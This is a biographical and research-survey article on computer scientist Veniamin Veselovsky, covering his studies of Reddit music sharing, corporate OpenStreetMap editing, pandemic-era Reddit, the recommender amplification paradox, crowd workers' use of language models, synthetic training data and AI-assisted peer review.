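# Veniamin Veselovsky: research on crowd work, synthetic data and multilingual language models

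## Career and early research on online platforms

Veniamin Veselovsky is a computer scientist who studies how people behave on online platforms and, since about 2023, how language models behave and how people use them. He is best known for co-writing a group of studies that measure how often paid online workers use a language model to do their tasks, and a paper on whether the Llama-2 models work internally in English. That paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics. His earlier research was mostly about Reddit, OpenStreetMap and YouTube.

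Most of this research falls under computational social science, the study of social behaviour with large digital datasets, computation and online experiments. Researchers in this field can count every link to a song that people posted on a website over ten years, whereas an ethnographer might interview a few dozen music fans. But platforms record what people did and rarely why, and their users are not a representative sample of any wider population.

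Crowd work consists of small tasks that many people do online for a small fee, through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. A requester posts a job, such as labelling an image, summarising a paragraph or filling in a survey, and workers take it up. Researchers use the results as data on human judgement, so it matters to them that the work was done by humans.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions. Such a model can write, answer questions and act on a computer, so it can do much of the text work that requesters pay crowd workers to do.

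### From Toronto to Princeton

Veselovsky began his research career at the University of Toronto, where he worked with the computer scientist Ashton Anderson and published his first conference paper in 2021. A July 2021 speaker biography on pretalx, *Veniamin Veselovsky*, describes him as a mathematics graduate of the university who was going on to study Digital Humanities at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. By 2022 his papers listed EPFL as his affiliation.

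It is less clear how long he stayed at EPFL and in what post. He worked with Robert West, but West's EPFL staff page, *Robert West*, doesn't list him among current or past doctoral students and gives no other title for him. He may have come as a master's student and stayed on in the lab as a researcher, but this is a guess.

He then moved to Princeton. An undated profile, *Veniamin Veselovsky* (Princeton Center for Information Technology Policy), describes him as a first-year PhD student in computer science, working with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the sociologist Matthew Salganik. It lists his interests as using AI methods to answer classic social science questions and using social science methods to study language models. The profile mentions the ACL award from August 2024, and *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and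 colleagues, 2025) gave Princeton as his affiliation in March 2025, so his first year was almost certainly 2024–25. On a normal schedule he would be in his third year in late 2026, but this is an estimate from those dates, not a confirmed current position.

He has kept publishing with Lausanne. West heads the Data Science & AI Lab, or dlab, which works on artificial intelligence, natural language processing and computational social science, with a stated focus on AI that is safe for humanity. West, in *Publications*, lists joint papers with Veselovsky into 2026, and a few other names keep coming back in them:

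| Co-author | Main papers with Veselovsky |
|---|---|
| Manoel Horta Ribeiro (EPFL doctorate 2024, at Princeton by March 2025) | the amplification paradox, the crowd-work studies, *Generating Faithful Synthetic Data*, *The AI Review Lottery* |
| Tim Davidson (doctoral student of West) | *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, *The AI Review Lottery* |
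| Chris Wendler | *Do Llamas Work in English?*, *Separating Tongue from Thought*, *Localized Cultural Knowledge* |
| Giovanni Monea | *Do Llamas Work in English?*, *Separating Tongue from Thought* |

Veselovsky also kept publishing with Anderson after the move. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists two more Reddit papers they wrote together from 2023, one on the pandemic and one, with Rachel Kim, on discussions of universal basic income.

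### Music on Reddit

Music scholars had long studied the social side of music through small case studies, while computer scientists had processed millions of songs with almost no information about who mentions them and where. In *Imagine All the People* (2021), Veselovsky, Waller and Anderson tried to combine the two approaches by studying which artists people share in different parts of Reddit, a discussion site divided into thousands of topical communities called subreddits.

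They searched for links to songs on Spotify and YouTube rather than for artists' names, because a search for "Pitbull", for example, mostly returns results about dogs rather than the rapper. After excluding artists with fewer than 20 shares, they had 1.3 million shares of 6,600 artists from 2006 to 2019.

To compare artists, they used a map of Reddit that Waller and Anderson had built earlier. The map was made with word2vec, an algorithm designed for words, which gives every subreddit a vector of 150 numbers so that subreddits with many commenters in common lie close together. The text of the comments is not used. An artist's position is the average of the vectors of the subreddits where people shared that artist, weighted by the number of shares. Clustering these positions produced 50 "social genres".

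Many of them match ordinary genres, because fans of metalcore post metalcore in r/Metalcore, but others do not. Rebecca Black and the Foo Fighters have a similarity of 0.98 out of a maximum of 1, although they sound nothing alike. People post "Friday" on Fridays and "My Hero" when somebody has done something heroic, sincerely or not. CSSLab's *reddit music* (2021), the Toronto lab's plain-language account, gives rickrolling as the standard case, where a promising link leads to Rick Astley instead. The researchers call this extra-musical sharing and score it by how much an artist's subreddits differ from one another, adjusting for popularity. The Pointer Sisters ("I'm So Excited") score highest and the K-pop group SHINee lowest.

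The 0.98 needs some caution because averaging pulls any artist whom people post all over the site towards the same middle. Two such artists will look alike even if the jokes behind the posts have nothing in common. The method finds only where a song appears, so the researchers had to work out why it appears there. They also report that newer music appears in younger contexts (a correlation of 0.55 across social genres), but "younger" here describes the subreddits, not the people posting.

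Veselovsky returned to the technique in *Tube2Vec* (2024), with Léopaul Boesinger, Horta Ribeiro and West, which builds social and semantic embeddings of YouTube channels.

### Paid editors on OpenStreetMap

OpenStreetMap is a free map of the world that anyone can edit. Volunteers started it in 2004, but companies including Apple, Amazon and Facebook now hire teams to work on it. Some volunteers worry about losing control of it. Since 2018, the project's guidelines have called for these teams to disclose themselves, but the disclosures are scattered across wiki pages, code repositories and user profiles, so nobody had a good count of corporate edits.

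In *An Automated Approach to Identifying Corporate Editing* (2022), Veselovsky, Sarkar and colleagues tried to identify paid mappers by their habits. They studied 35,479 people who had each submitted more than 50 batches of edits between 2018 and June 2021. The 2,393 who had declared a corporate employer on their profiles served as the known cases.

Editing during office hours was the best clue that someone was a corporate mapper. These hours were hard to determine because OpenStreetMap stores all times in UTC, and the location of an edit is a poor guide to where the mapper is, since people can trace roads in another country from satellite images. The team therefore counted each person's edits for every one of the 168 hours of the week, shifted the resulting curve to best fit the typical nine-to-five curve of known corporate mappers, and measured the remaining distance. An earlier blog post,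 *An Automated Approach to Identifying Corporate Editing Activity* (Veselovsky, 2021), showed that Facebook's mappers seemed to follow two routines about eight hours apart, which became one after realignment. Of the 500 people closest to the corporate curve, 95.4% were known corporate mappers.

The final classifier also used other features, such as how widely a person's edits spread over the globe and which software they used. In a held-out test set, it found 89% of the known corporate mappers (its recall), and 78% of those it flagged were known cases (its precision). A model using only editing hours performed nearly as well as one using the best set of features, scoring 0.907 against 0.931 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

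Based on these predictions, the corporate share of all edits grew from about 5% in 2018 to nearly 20% in the first half of 2021. Companies mostly draw roads, and they made 29% of highway edits but only 3% of amenity edits, compared with 13% of all edits over the period.

Across the full dataset, the classifier flagged 350 people who were not on the original list. Thirty of them had declared an employer in a form the first search missed. The other 320 included mappers for the United nations and regulars of a humanitarian mapping group, so the method detects people who map as if it were a job. Veselovsky's 2021 post had reported between 1,300 and 3,000 extra names from earlier models, which suggests that the number depends considerably on modelling choices. The growth figure seems more reliable, since declared corporate mappers far outnumber the doubtful ones. It may still be somewhat too high,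 because people who left a paid team before disclosure became customary are easier to miss, and they would belong to the early years.

A later paper, *Web2Wiki* (2026), written with Tiziano Piccardi, Anderson, West and Akhil Arora, examined how sites across the web link to Wikipedia, another volunteer project.

### Reddit during the pandemic

Nearly every online platform reported a surge in activity in 2020. In *Reddit in the Time of COVID*, Veselovsky and Anderson (2023) asked how unusual Reddit's surge was, who drove it and whether it lasted. They used all Reddit comments and submissions from December 2005 to June 2022, including almost 13 billion comments by 89 million users.

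To avoid mistaking Reddit's ordinary growth for an effect of the pandemic, they fitted a forecasting tool, Prophet, to each measure up to February 2020 and projected it to June 2022 as an estimate of Reddit without COVID. They measured the change as the difference between this forecast and the actual data. In a separate check, they forecast every month since 2015 from the months before it. For new users, active users, comments and submissions, the forecasts were least accurate in April or May 2020.

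Much of the surge faded. Two years on, the numbers of new and active users were back on their old growth curves and submissions were 3.6% below theirs; only comments and the number of active subreddits stayed above forecast. Long-standing users had become more active, while pandemic newcomers commented less and left sooner than earlier newcomers had. (The drop in retention around the 2016 US election was larger.)

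The changes in what people discussed lasted longer. Earlier bursts of growth had each centered on one subject, such as politics or investing, but the growth in 2020 was spread across communities with little in common. The share of all comments posted in pornographic and other "not safe for work" communities rose from 6.7% to 13%. Newcomers' interests also differed from those of people who had joined a year earlier, and this difference clearly jumped in February 2020.

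Veselovsky and Anderson present their findings as documentation and make no causal claim, which seems right. A 28-month forecast assumes the old trend would have continued, so the difference between the forecast and the actual figures includes the effects of anything else that changed at Reddit in that time. They suspect this is true of the fall in submissions.

### The amplification paradox

After studying user behaviour, Veselovsky worked with West and Horta Ribeiro on how recommendation algorithms affect users. Two bodies of research on YouTube seemed to contradict each other. In several automated audits, bots that watched a video and then followed the recommendations drifted towards partisan or conspiratorial videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) and Chen and colleagues (2022) instead examined real people's browsing records. They found that viewers often reached extreme videos from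 other websites, and that such videos were not especially common late in long sessions driven by recommendations. This raised the question of why the algorithm, if it favours extreme content, does not drive people to consume it.

In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) simulated 600 users, ordered from most left-wing to most right-wing, and 600 items in five topics: 75 Far Left, 125 Left, 200 Center, 125 Right and 75 Far Right. Each item has a utility for each user, a number representing how much that user wants it. Center items appeal moderately to a broad range of users. Far Right items appeal strongly to the few most right-wing users and hardly at all to anyone else, and Far Left items follow the same pattern among the most left-wing users.

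The recommender knows none of this. It uses collaborative filtering, which suggests to a user what similar users have consumed. For user *i* and item *j* it computes the score

$$\hat{s}_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{k} \cos(s_i, s_k)\, s_{kj}}{\sum_{k} \cos(s_i, s_k)}$$

where *k* runs over the ten users whose histories are most like that of *i*, the cosine measures how alike two histories are, and $s_{kj}$ is 1 if user *k* has consumed the item and 0 if not. In each round the user sees 20 items and picks one.

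To say whether the recommender amplifies a topic, one needs a baseline. The authors use relative utility, the share of a user's consumption that a topic *q* would have if the user chose freely from the whole catalogue *C*, with odds proportional to utility $m_{ij}$:

$$r_{iq} = \frac{\sum_{j \in q} m_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in C} m_{ij}}$$

If a user's relative utility for Left items is 25% but half of what the user consumes is Left, the recommender has amplified the topic. If less than 25% of what the user consumes is Left, it has deamplified the topic.

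The simulation first fills the system with histories of users who choose by preference. It then replaces one user's history with a single item and tracks what happens over the next rounds. The researchers ran this in two ways.

In the first run, the user picks at random among the recommendations, as an audit bot in effect does. Wherever these users start, they see more and more of both extremes. For those who start with a Far Right item, the Far Right share of recommendations rises modestly, from about 13% in the first step to about 17% in the twentieth. Far Right items make up 12.5% of the catalogue, so the first step is close to what a random draw would give.

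In the second run, users choose items according to their preferences. Those who start in the Center are rarely offered extreme items and rarely choose them. Even users who start on the Far Right consume no more Far Right material than their relative utility would predict, and on average the recommender deamplifies both extremes. The same algorithm can therefore produce either the auditors' finding or the browsing researchers' finding, depending on how users choose.

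The mechanism does not depend on ideology, because the recommender uses only data on who consumed what. A harmless niche like Japanese carpentry might behave in the same way, according to the paper. The paper concludes that audits that ignore users' choices are a poor guide to how common radicalisation or "rabbit holes" are.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare the model to an existence proof, because it shows that at least one simple, reasonable set-up produces both findings. It does not show that the same thing happens on YouTube, whose recommender is far more complicated. They tried only one set of parameters, so it is unclear how sensitive the result is to that choice. The "deamplified" result also depends on the chosen baseline, a person who browses an entire catalogue with perfect knowledge of their own tastes, which no YouTube user does. The paper suggests that people with extreme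 tastes turn to subscriptions and other websites for what the recommender does not offer, but the model does not include other websites.

The most serious gap, to my mind's eye of any critic of recommenders, is that preferences never change.

People who worry about radicalisation think that watching such videos gives viewers a taste for more of them, but a simulation in which viewers' tastes are fixed cannot show this effect. It also leaves out the creators, who may make more extreme videos if the algorithm rewards them for it.

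Later evidence fits the general pattern but does not settle the matter. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports experiments on two collections of items with content warnings, such as those for gore. Personalised recommenders amplified these items least and tended to deamplify them. A list of the most popular items amplified them most in one collection, and random suggestions did so in the other. However, the experiments used each user's own history as the baseline and did not concern politics. In a 2024 study, Horta Ribeiro and West joined Hosseinmardi and others in using "counterfactual bots" to estimate the causal effect of YouTube's recommender, which the simulation could not do.

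## Measuring and reducing language model use by crowd workers

By the spring of 2023, several studies had reported that ChatGPT labelled text better than crowd workers did, and some social scientists had begun to use language models in place of survey respondents. Veselovsky's group was itself testing ChatGPT as a source of training data. To check such work, researchers need answers from people, which they can get cheaply by hiring crowd workers. But crowd workers are paid by the task, so they have a reason to use ChatGPT to do the tasks, and answers written by ChatGPT are useless as a human benchmark. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) tried to find out how many workers were already doing this.

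### One task on Mechanical Turk

The team reran part of a 2019 experiment on how information gets lost as people pass it on. Each worker read the abstract of a medical paper from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and summarised it in about 100 words for one dollar. The 16 abstracts covered vaccination, breast cancer, cardiovascular disease and nutrition. The task is tedious for a person but easy for a language model, and machine-written summaries would have defeated the purpose of the 2019 experiment. That experiment also provided summaries that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. Around 1 June 2023 the team collected 48 summaries from 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 46 after removing duplicates.

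Ready-made detectors did poorly on this material. GPTZero, a commercial detector, identified only six of ten summaries that the team had made with ChatGPT. The team therefore trained its own classifier by fine-tuning e5-base, a small general-purpose text model, to tell human from synthetic text. The human examples were the 16 abstracts and 128 summaries from 2019. The synthetic examples were 320 summaries that the team generated by giving ChatGPT the workers' instructions. The classifier was 99% accurate on summaries held back from training, and 97% accurate when the test used only abstracts that were not in the training data. This suggests that ChatGPT's summaries have recognisable features on this task.

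The classifier gives each text a score *z*, called a logit, which converts to a probability that the text is synthetic:

$$P(\text{synthetic}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The estimate depends on the cutoff chosen for the classifier's score. With a cutoff of 0, which corresponds to a probability of 50%, the classifier flags 21 of the 46 summaries, or 46% (95% confidence interval 31% to 61%). With a cutoff of 4, a probability of about 98%, it flags 15, or 33% (20% to 45%). The paper's headline range of 33–46% runs between these two estimates and is not a confidence interval. The sampling error is much wider, and neither confidence interval accounts for mistakes by the classifier.

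The team checked the classifier against the web page's keystroke logs, which the classifier did not use. Workers had typed five summaries entirely in the text box, and at the stricter cutoff the classifier labelled all five human. That is weak evidence of a low false-positive rate, since a detector that wrongly flagged 45% of human texts would still get all five right about one time in twenty. The 41 pasted summaries are more informative. Many workers paste in chunks of the abstract and rearrange them, so pasting alone proves little. The team therefore measured the longest stretch of text each summary shared with its abstract. In 13 summaries it was under 10% of the abstract's length, which suggests the pasted text came from elsewhere. The classifier flagged ten of those 13.

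Keystroke logging reduces workers' privacy. The team recorded only what workers did in the text box and what they copied and pasted on the page, and warned that broader tracking could be a problem.

Horta Ribeiro announced the result in a tweet that Futurism quoted: "One of our key sources of human data is no longer fully 'human!'" The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) later reported, without most of the context, that the study found up to 46% of the platform's workers using AI. The study found 15 to 21 suspicious summaries on a task chosen partly because language models do it well. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear whether the result generalises to other tasks, but its subtitle, which says crowd workers "widely" use language models for text production, encourages the broader reading.

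### From flagged texts to a prevalence estimate

A month later the group repeated the task on Prolific, a platform built for researchers, with three new co-authors, including Andrew Gordon, who worked for Prolific. Veselovsky and colleagues posted the results in October 2023 and published them in *Communications of the ACM* in March 2025.

The published article reports 161 workers in the first study and the preprint reports 168, a difference too small to matter. Both give the same percentages, which probably come from the larger set, because the main estimate of 33.3% matches 56 of 168 and no whole number out of 161 rounds to it.

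This time the team had more training text (1,440 synthetic summaries from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 724 human ones). They estimated prevalence, the share of summaries written with a language model, in three ways. The first, classify-and-count, counts every summary with a probability above 50% of being written with a language model, and it gave an estimate of 33.3% (25.9% to 40.1%).

The second averages the probabilities, so a summary with a probability of 70% adds 0.7 to the count. This uses more information, but it works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the texts scored at 70% are synthetic. The team rescaled the classifier's scores to improve their calibration and got an estimate of 35.2% (29.8% to 40.6%).

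The third corrects the raw count for the classifier's known errors. Suppose it wrongly flags a share $\alpha_0$ of human texts and misses a share $\alpha_1$ of synthetic ones. If the true prevalence is *p*, the share *f* of texts that it flags will on average be

$$f = \alpha_0(1-p) + (1-\alpha_1)\,p \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{f-\alpha_0}{1-\alpha_0-\alpha_1}$$

If the classifier flags 333 of 1,000 summaries, and has illustrative error rates of 2% for false positives and 8% for false negatives, the estimated synthetic share is *p* = (0.333 − 0.02) / 0.90, or about 34.8%. This matches the 333 flags, since 348 synthetic summaries would produce about 320 correct flags and 652 human ones about 13 false positives. With the team's own error rates, the correction gave 35.4% (27.8% to 43.0%).

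The three results agree closely, but they all depend on the same classifier, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The team estimated the classifier's error rates on the training data, where the synthetic texts came straight from the model, and workers who rewrite half of ChatGPT's output are harder to detect. If the classifier missed 30% of synthetic texts in the example above, the same 333 flags would mean a prevalence of 46%.

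The classifier could also produce more false alarms than the training data suggest. It flagged 55% of the summaries where workers had pasted text and 9% of those where they had not. If every flag in the second group were a mistake, and the classifier flagged 9% of human-written texts in general, the estimate in the example would fall to about 29%. GPTZero flagged 28.5% of the same summaries. The data support little more than a rough estimate of 30% for this task.

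### Requests and hurdles

In the second study, on 23 July 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 720 people to nine versions of the task, in a 3 × 3 design that varied the request workers received and the obstacle to copying text. Some workers got no special request. Others got an indirect one, which asked for the best human responses possible and a summary in their own words. The rest got a direct request not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, which added that the researchers would be monitoring. Within each of these groups, some workers faced no obstacle, some saw the abstract as an image so that they could not copy its text, and the rest had copy-paste disabled.

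Each cell below gives the estimated share of LLM use (the average of the classifier's probabilities), followed in brackets by the share of workers who later admitted it in a survey.

| | No hurdle | Abstract as image | Copy-paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% (15.8%) | 21.5% (10.4%) | 24.1% (4.9%) |
| Indirect request | 28.5% (13.2%) | 19.8% (6.6%) | 19.3% (3.6%) |
| Direct request | 24.0% (3.0%) | 15.9% (6.6%) | 15.8% (9.1%) |

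The direct request and the image together reduced estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%, a fall of just over 40%. In a statistical model of all nine groups, the direct request and both hurdles had significant effects, while the indirect request made almost no difference (2 percentage points, p = 0.38). The starting point of 27.6% is well below the 35.2% that the same method gave on the same platform three weeks earlier. Sampling error can explain the difference, but a gap this large is a good reason to treat all of these figures as approximate.

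The survey promised workers that their answers would not count against them. To check how honest those answers were, the team looked for two signs that rarely flag someone who hasn't used a language model. One was four blank lines at the end of a response, which appeared when text was copied in a certain way from ChatGPT's website. The other was finishing faster than a person who reads 400 words a minute and types 80 could. The team flagged 31 workers this way, and only 11 of them admitted using a language model. Of the remaining 689 workers, 31 admitted it.

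The table also shows that, without hurdles, the direct request cut the share of workers who admitted using a language model from 15.8% to 3.0%, while estimated use fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. The groups are small, but the request seems to have reduced admissions more than actual use.

The authors note that hurdles have a similar drawback, since researchers who disable copy-paste can no longer use pasting to detect language model use. Xu and Malkin (2026) had this problem in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, when they disabled copy-paste for 51 Mechanical Turk workers in 2025. About 14% of the responses arrived without keystroke data, probably because the workers had switched off the script, and 29% were junk, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policies. They advise researchers to leave copy-paste on and record it.

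Veselovsky and his co-authors don't think all this use is misconduct. "We must be careful not to conflate LLM use with cheating," they write. Nobody had told the workers in the first Prolific study to avoid ChatGPT, and in some studies using it could improve the results. They also ask whether text written with a spellchecker is synthetic. Separating use from cheating is fair to the workers, but it makes the estimates harder to interpret, because the classifier does not distinguish between pasting in a finished answer and using ChatGPT to tidy up a draft.

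### Better summaries, but more alike

The summaries that the classifier flagged were better by one measure, keeping 40.1% of the keywords for each medical study's participants, treatment and outcomes, compared with 31.2% for the others. Asking workers directly not to use ChatGPT lowered this score by 5.8%. The authors suspect that these workers also became reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract.

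The flagged summaries were also more uniform. For each abstract, the team compared every pair of summaries and measured the longest sequence of words that both contained in the same order. The homogeneity score was 45.6% for summaries classed as synthetic and 27.1% for those classed as human. Part of this gap could come from the classifier itself, since it flags texts that share ChatGPT's style. But Xu and Malkin found the same pattern when they identified suspected users by copy-paste behaviour and self-reports instead of style. Those people's answers to an open question had an average similarity of 0.535, against 0.347 for everyone else's.

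Uniform answers are a problem for opinion research, which often aims to measure differences between people, though they do no harm when a requester wants one good summary. In Xu and Malkin's survey on how drone operators should handle personal data, 29.6% of the human answers were in favour of deleting the data, compared with 11.1% of the suspected LLM answers. A researcher who pooled the two would underestimate how many people want deletion. Veselovsky and colleagues give attitudes to climate change as another example, because earlier studies found that language models lean towards pro-environmental answers and the views of liberal, wealthy people.

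The same share of AI answers can distort some studies more than others. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, cite two simulations. In one, 10% AI assistance shrank a treatment effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, as expected if a tenth of the answers show no effect. In the other, a 4.4% share inflated an estimate by 2.3 percentage points.

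Crowd workers' use of language models also concerns AI developers, who buy text and labels from them. The crowd-work papers cite research by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who found that models trained on generated text lose the rare cases first. Developers who pay for human data to avoid this may receive text that workers produced with ChatGPT, at a higher price than generating it themselves.

Veselovsky and colleagues therefore recommend requests and hurdles, despite the drawbacks, when researchers need data that represent human behaviour or opinion and the diversity of the answers matters.

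### Later measurements

The authors expected their numbers to become outdated quickly and predicted that workers would start using language models for other kinds of tasks, including multiple-choice questions.

Many researchers have since run into the problem. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language processing. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed LLM use. Most of the 44 took unusually fast completion as a sign of it, but speed may be an unreliable indicator. In the 2023 experiment, workers who admitted LLM use took 22% less time, whereas the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using LLMs took longer than others, although the difference was not significant.

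In 2023, LLM use had looked much the same on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. When Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on both platforms in the summer of 2025, they suspected LLM use by 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, and some of the Mechanical Turk workers who reported using AI may have been clicking at random. Two fifths of the Mechanical Turk group also had closely related IP addresses, so the 83.7% figure may reflect a few coordinated operations more than the habits of ordinary workers. Researchers cannot repeat the comparison because Amazon Mechanical Turk closed permanently on September 30, 2026.

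The largest study so far, by Sehgal and colleagues from October 2026, is also the hardest to reconcile with the early estimates. They matched timestamps in ChatGPT histories to workers' submission records instead of running a detector on finished answers. Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly had donated the histories for an earlier study. The data covered 408 workers and 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. For chats that overlapped with a task, they then had a language model judge whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer.

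Workers had used language models in 1.00% of submissions (0.72% to 1.32%), with no detectable rise over three years. Although 68% of the workers had used one at least once, 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

Sehgal and colleagues rightly consider this compatible with the earlier result. Veselovsky's group measured one task that suits ChatGPT unusually well, while the 1% is an average over more than 127,000 studies, most of which probably give workers little reason to use it. If 3% of submissions came from tasks like the medical summaries, and workers used ChatGPT for a third of those, the average would be 1% even with no use elsewhere. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, still puts reported use in text-rich crowd work at close to a third. The early estimate is therefore reasonably accurate for that kind of task, but far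 too high for crowd work in general.

The 1% estimate could be too low because the researchers saw only ChatGPT histories, and three quarters of the donors also used another AI service more than once a month. People who rely on ChatGPT for paid studies may also be less willing to share their chats. Of the 767 people who had donated histories, the 425 who also shared their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as often as the rest, but that comparison leaves out everyone who never donated a history. However, the sample also excluded people who rarely use ChatGPT, which pushes the estimate up.

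The prediction about other tasks was qualitatively correct. More than half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector for free-text questions does not cover. Workers also ran little risk of being refused payment. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and chats showing that the study prohibited AI.

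Self-reports of AI use remain unreliable. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% said they had ever used AI to help with a study. An indirect method, which asks people only how many statements on a list are true of them, gave an estimate of 14%. But about 63% of Prolific workers use ChatGPT weekly, and if they resemble the donors, about 43% of all workers should have used AI in a study at least once. Either people won't admit this even anonymously, or they forget.

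These figures all concern people who consult a chatbot. A newer worry is AI agents that complete whole surveys by themselves, and estimates of how common they are conflict. According to Sehgal and colleagues' summary, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* that agents made up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, which appears to describe the same study, reports that a detection tool flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific built the tool and funded the study. Gordon and Rothschild both co-wrote the crowd-work paper with Veselovsky.

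*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher numbers. Between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some who failed online may have been human, since people who rush through a survey at home might fail more often than people in a lab. That could explain part of the gap, but it seems unlikely to explain a failure rate as high as 41%.

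Plain requests not to use AI may work better on agents than on people. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin gave their drone survey to three commercial browser agents. Gemini's agent completed none of its 90 attempts. Claude's completed 35 of 60 attempts when the survey didn't ask respondents to avoid AI, and none of 30 when it did. Perplexity's completed seven of 30 when asked to avoid AI, and each time chose the option that it could not guarantee an AI-free response. However, these were off-the-shelf products with one-line prompts, and somebody who fills in surveys for money would have good reason to write a better prompt.

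## Synthetic data, AI-assisted peer review and negotiating models

In May 2023, shortly before the first of the crowd-work studies, much the same group was trying to generate text with language models for use as training data. In the crowd-work studies, such text was contamination. Veselovsky and his Lausanne colleagues later studied language models in bargaining and scientific peer review.

### Making synthetic text resemble real text

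Social scientists who want to measure sarcasm across millions of posts usually train a small classifier on examples that people have labeled. Less than 1% of social media posts are sarcastic, so annotators who label random posts will find very few sarcastic ones. In *Generating Faithful Synthetic Data with Large Language Models* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied what goes wrong when researchers ask ChatGPT to write the examples instead.

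Synthetic data are faithful if their distribution matches that of the real data the researcher cares about, in topics, style and kinds of sarcasm. ChatGPT's synthetic texts were not faithful. Three of the authors compared hundreds of them with real texts and could easily tell them apart. ChatGPT's texts covered only a few topics and their sarcasm was superficial, with many sentences beginning with "Oh" or "Wow".

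To remedy this, the researchers mainly tried grounding, which puts a real text into the prompt. As an invented example, a simple prompt might ask for ten sarcastic tweets and get "Oh great, another Monday!" A grounded prompt would include a real tweet, such as "third bus in a row gone straight past the stop", and ask for a sarcastic version. ChatGPT might then write "love how the 42 speeds up when it sees us", which takes its topic from a real complaint. The researchers also asked for a non-sarcastic version of each text to keep the two classes balanced. In a variant, ChatGPT wrote new texts with a similar meaning instead of rewriting the original.

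They combined grounding with two other strategies. In taxonomy-based generation, ChatGPT first lists ways to be sarcastic, such as understatement or rhetorical questions, and then rewrites the text in one of those ways. In filtering, a second classifier, trained to distinguish real text from synthetic text, is used to discard the generated texts that look most artificial.

To compare the strategies, the team trained the same small classifier on each synthetic dataset and tested it on real tweets. They scored it by macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

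$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the sarcastic and non-sarcastic classes. It is more useful than accuracy here because a classifier that labels every tweet non-sarcastic is 77% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.43.

| Training data | Macro-F1 | Share of texts that passed as real |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.48 | 4% |
| Grounding (two versions) | 0.55 | 13% and 15% |
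| Grounding + taxonomy | 0.51 | 20% |
| Grounding + filtering | 0.26 | 56% |
| Real labelled tweets | 0.60 | 95% |

Grounding worked best and closed a little over half the gap between the simple prompt and real data. The taxonomy made the texts look more real but made the classifier worse, perhaps because the prompts gave every kind of sarcasm equal weight, although a few kinds dominate in practice. These are single scores without error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise.

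Filtering produced a classifier that was only 27% accurate, roughly what one would get by calling nearly every tweet sarcastic. The filter may have removed far more examples of one class than of the other, but this is a guess. The 56% in the last column means little, because the filter had selected texts by the same criterion.

ChatGPT scored 0.59 when the team asked it to label the test tweets directly, higher than every classifier trained on its output. The remaining arguments for synthetic data are practical, such as the low cost of running a small model on millions of posts. Grounding requires real posts from the population of interest, although they don't need labels. In the experiment, these posts came from the same collection as the test tweets, which probably helped.

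*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) cites this result alongside a study by Møller and colleagues, who found that human labels generally matched or outperformed synthetic data, but that synthetic examples could help with rare classes. The two findings are consistent, since sarcasm is a rare class.

### The AI review lottery

Peer reviewers, who are usually unpaid, also do text work that a language model could do for them. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) investigated how many reviewers used one and whether this affected which papers were accepted. They studied the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference that publishes all its reviews, even for rejected papers. It had 7,404 submissions and 28,028 reviews.

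The team ran every review through GPTZero, the detector that had done poorly in the crowd-work study. They counted a review as AI-assisted if GPTZero gave a probability below 50% that it was entirely human, which flagged 17.4% of the reviews. GPTZero also flagged about 1.7% of reviews from before ChatGPT, presumably false alarms, and subtracting these left 15.8%. They call this a lower bound because they did not correct for AI-assisted reviews that GPTZero missed, but the estimate depends on the cutoff, and the strictest one they tried gives just over 7%.

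AI-assisted reviews might have gone to better papers, so the team compared reviews of the same paper. In 3,357 submissions with both kinds of review, the AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.19) on a scale from 1 to 10. When two reviews gave different scores, the AI-assisted one was higher in 53.4% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference.

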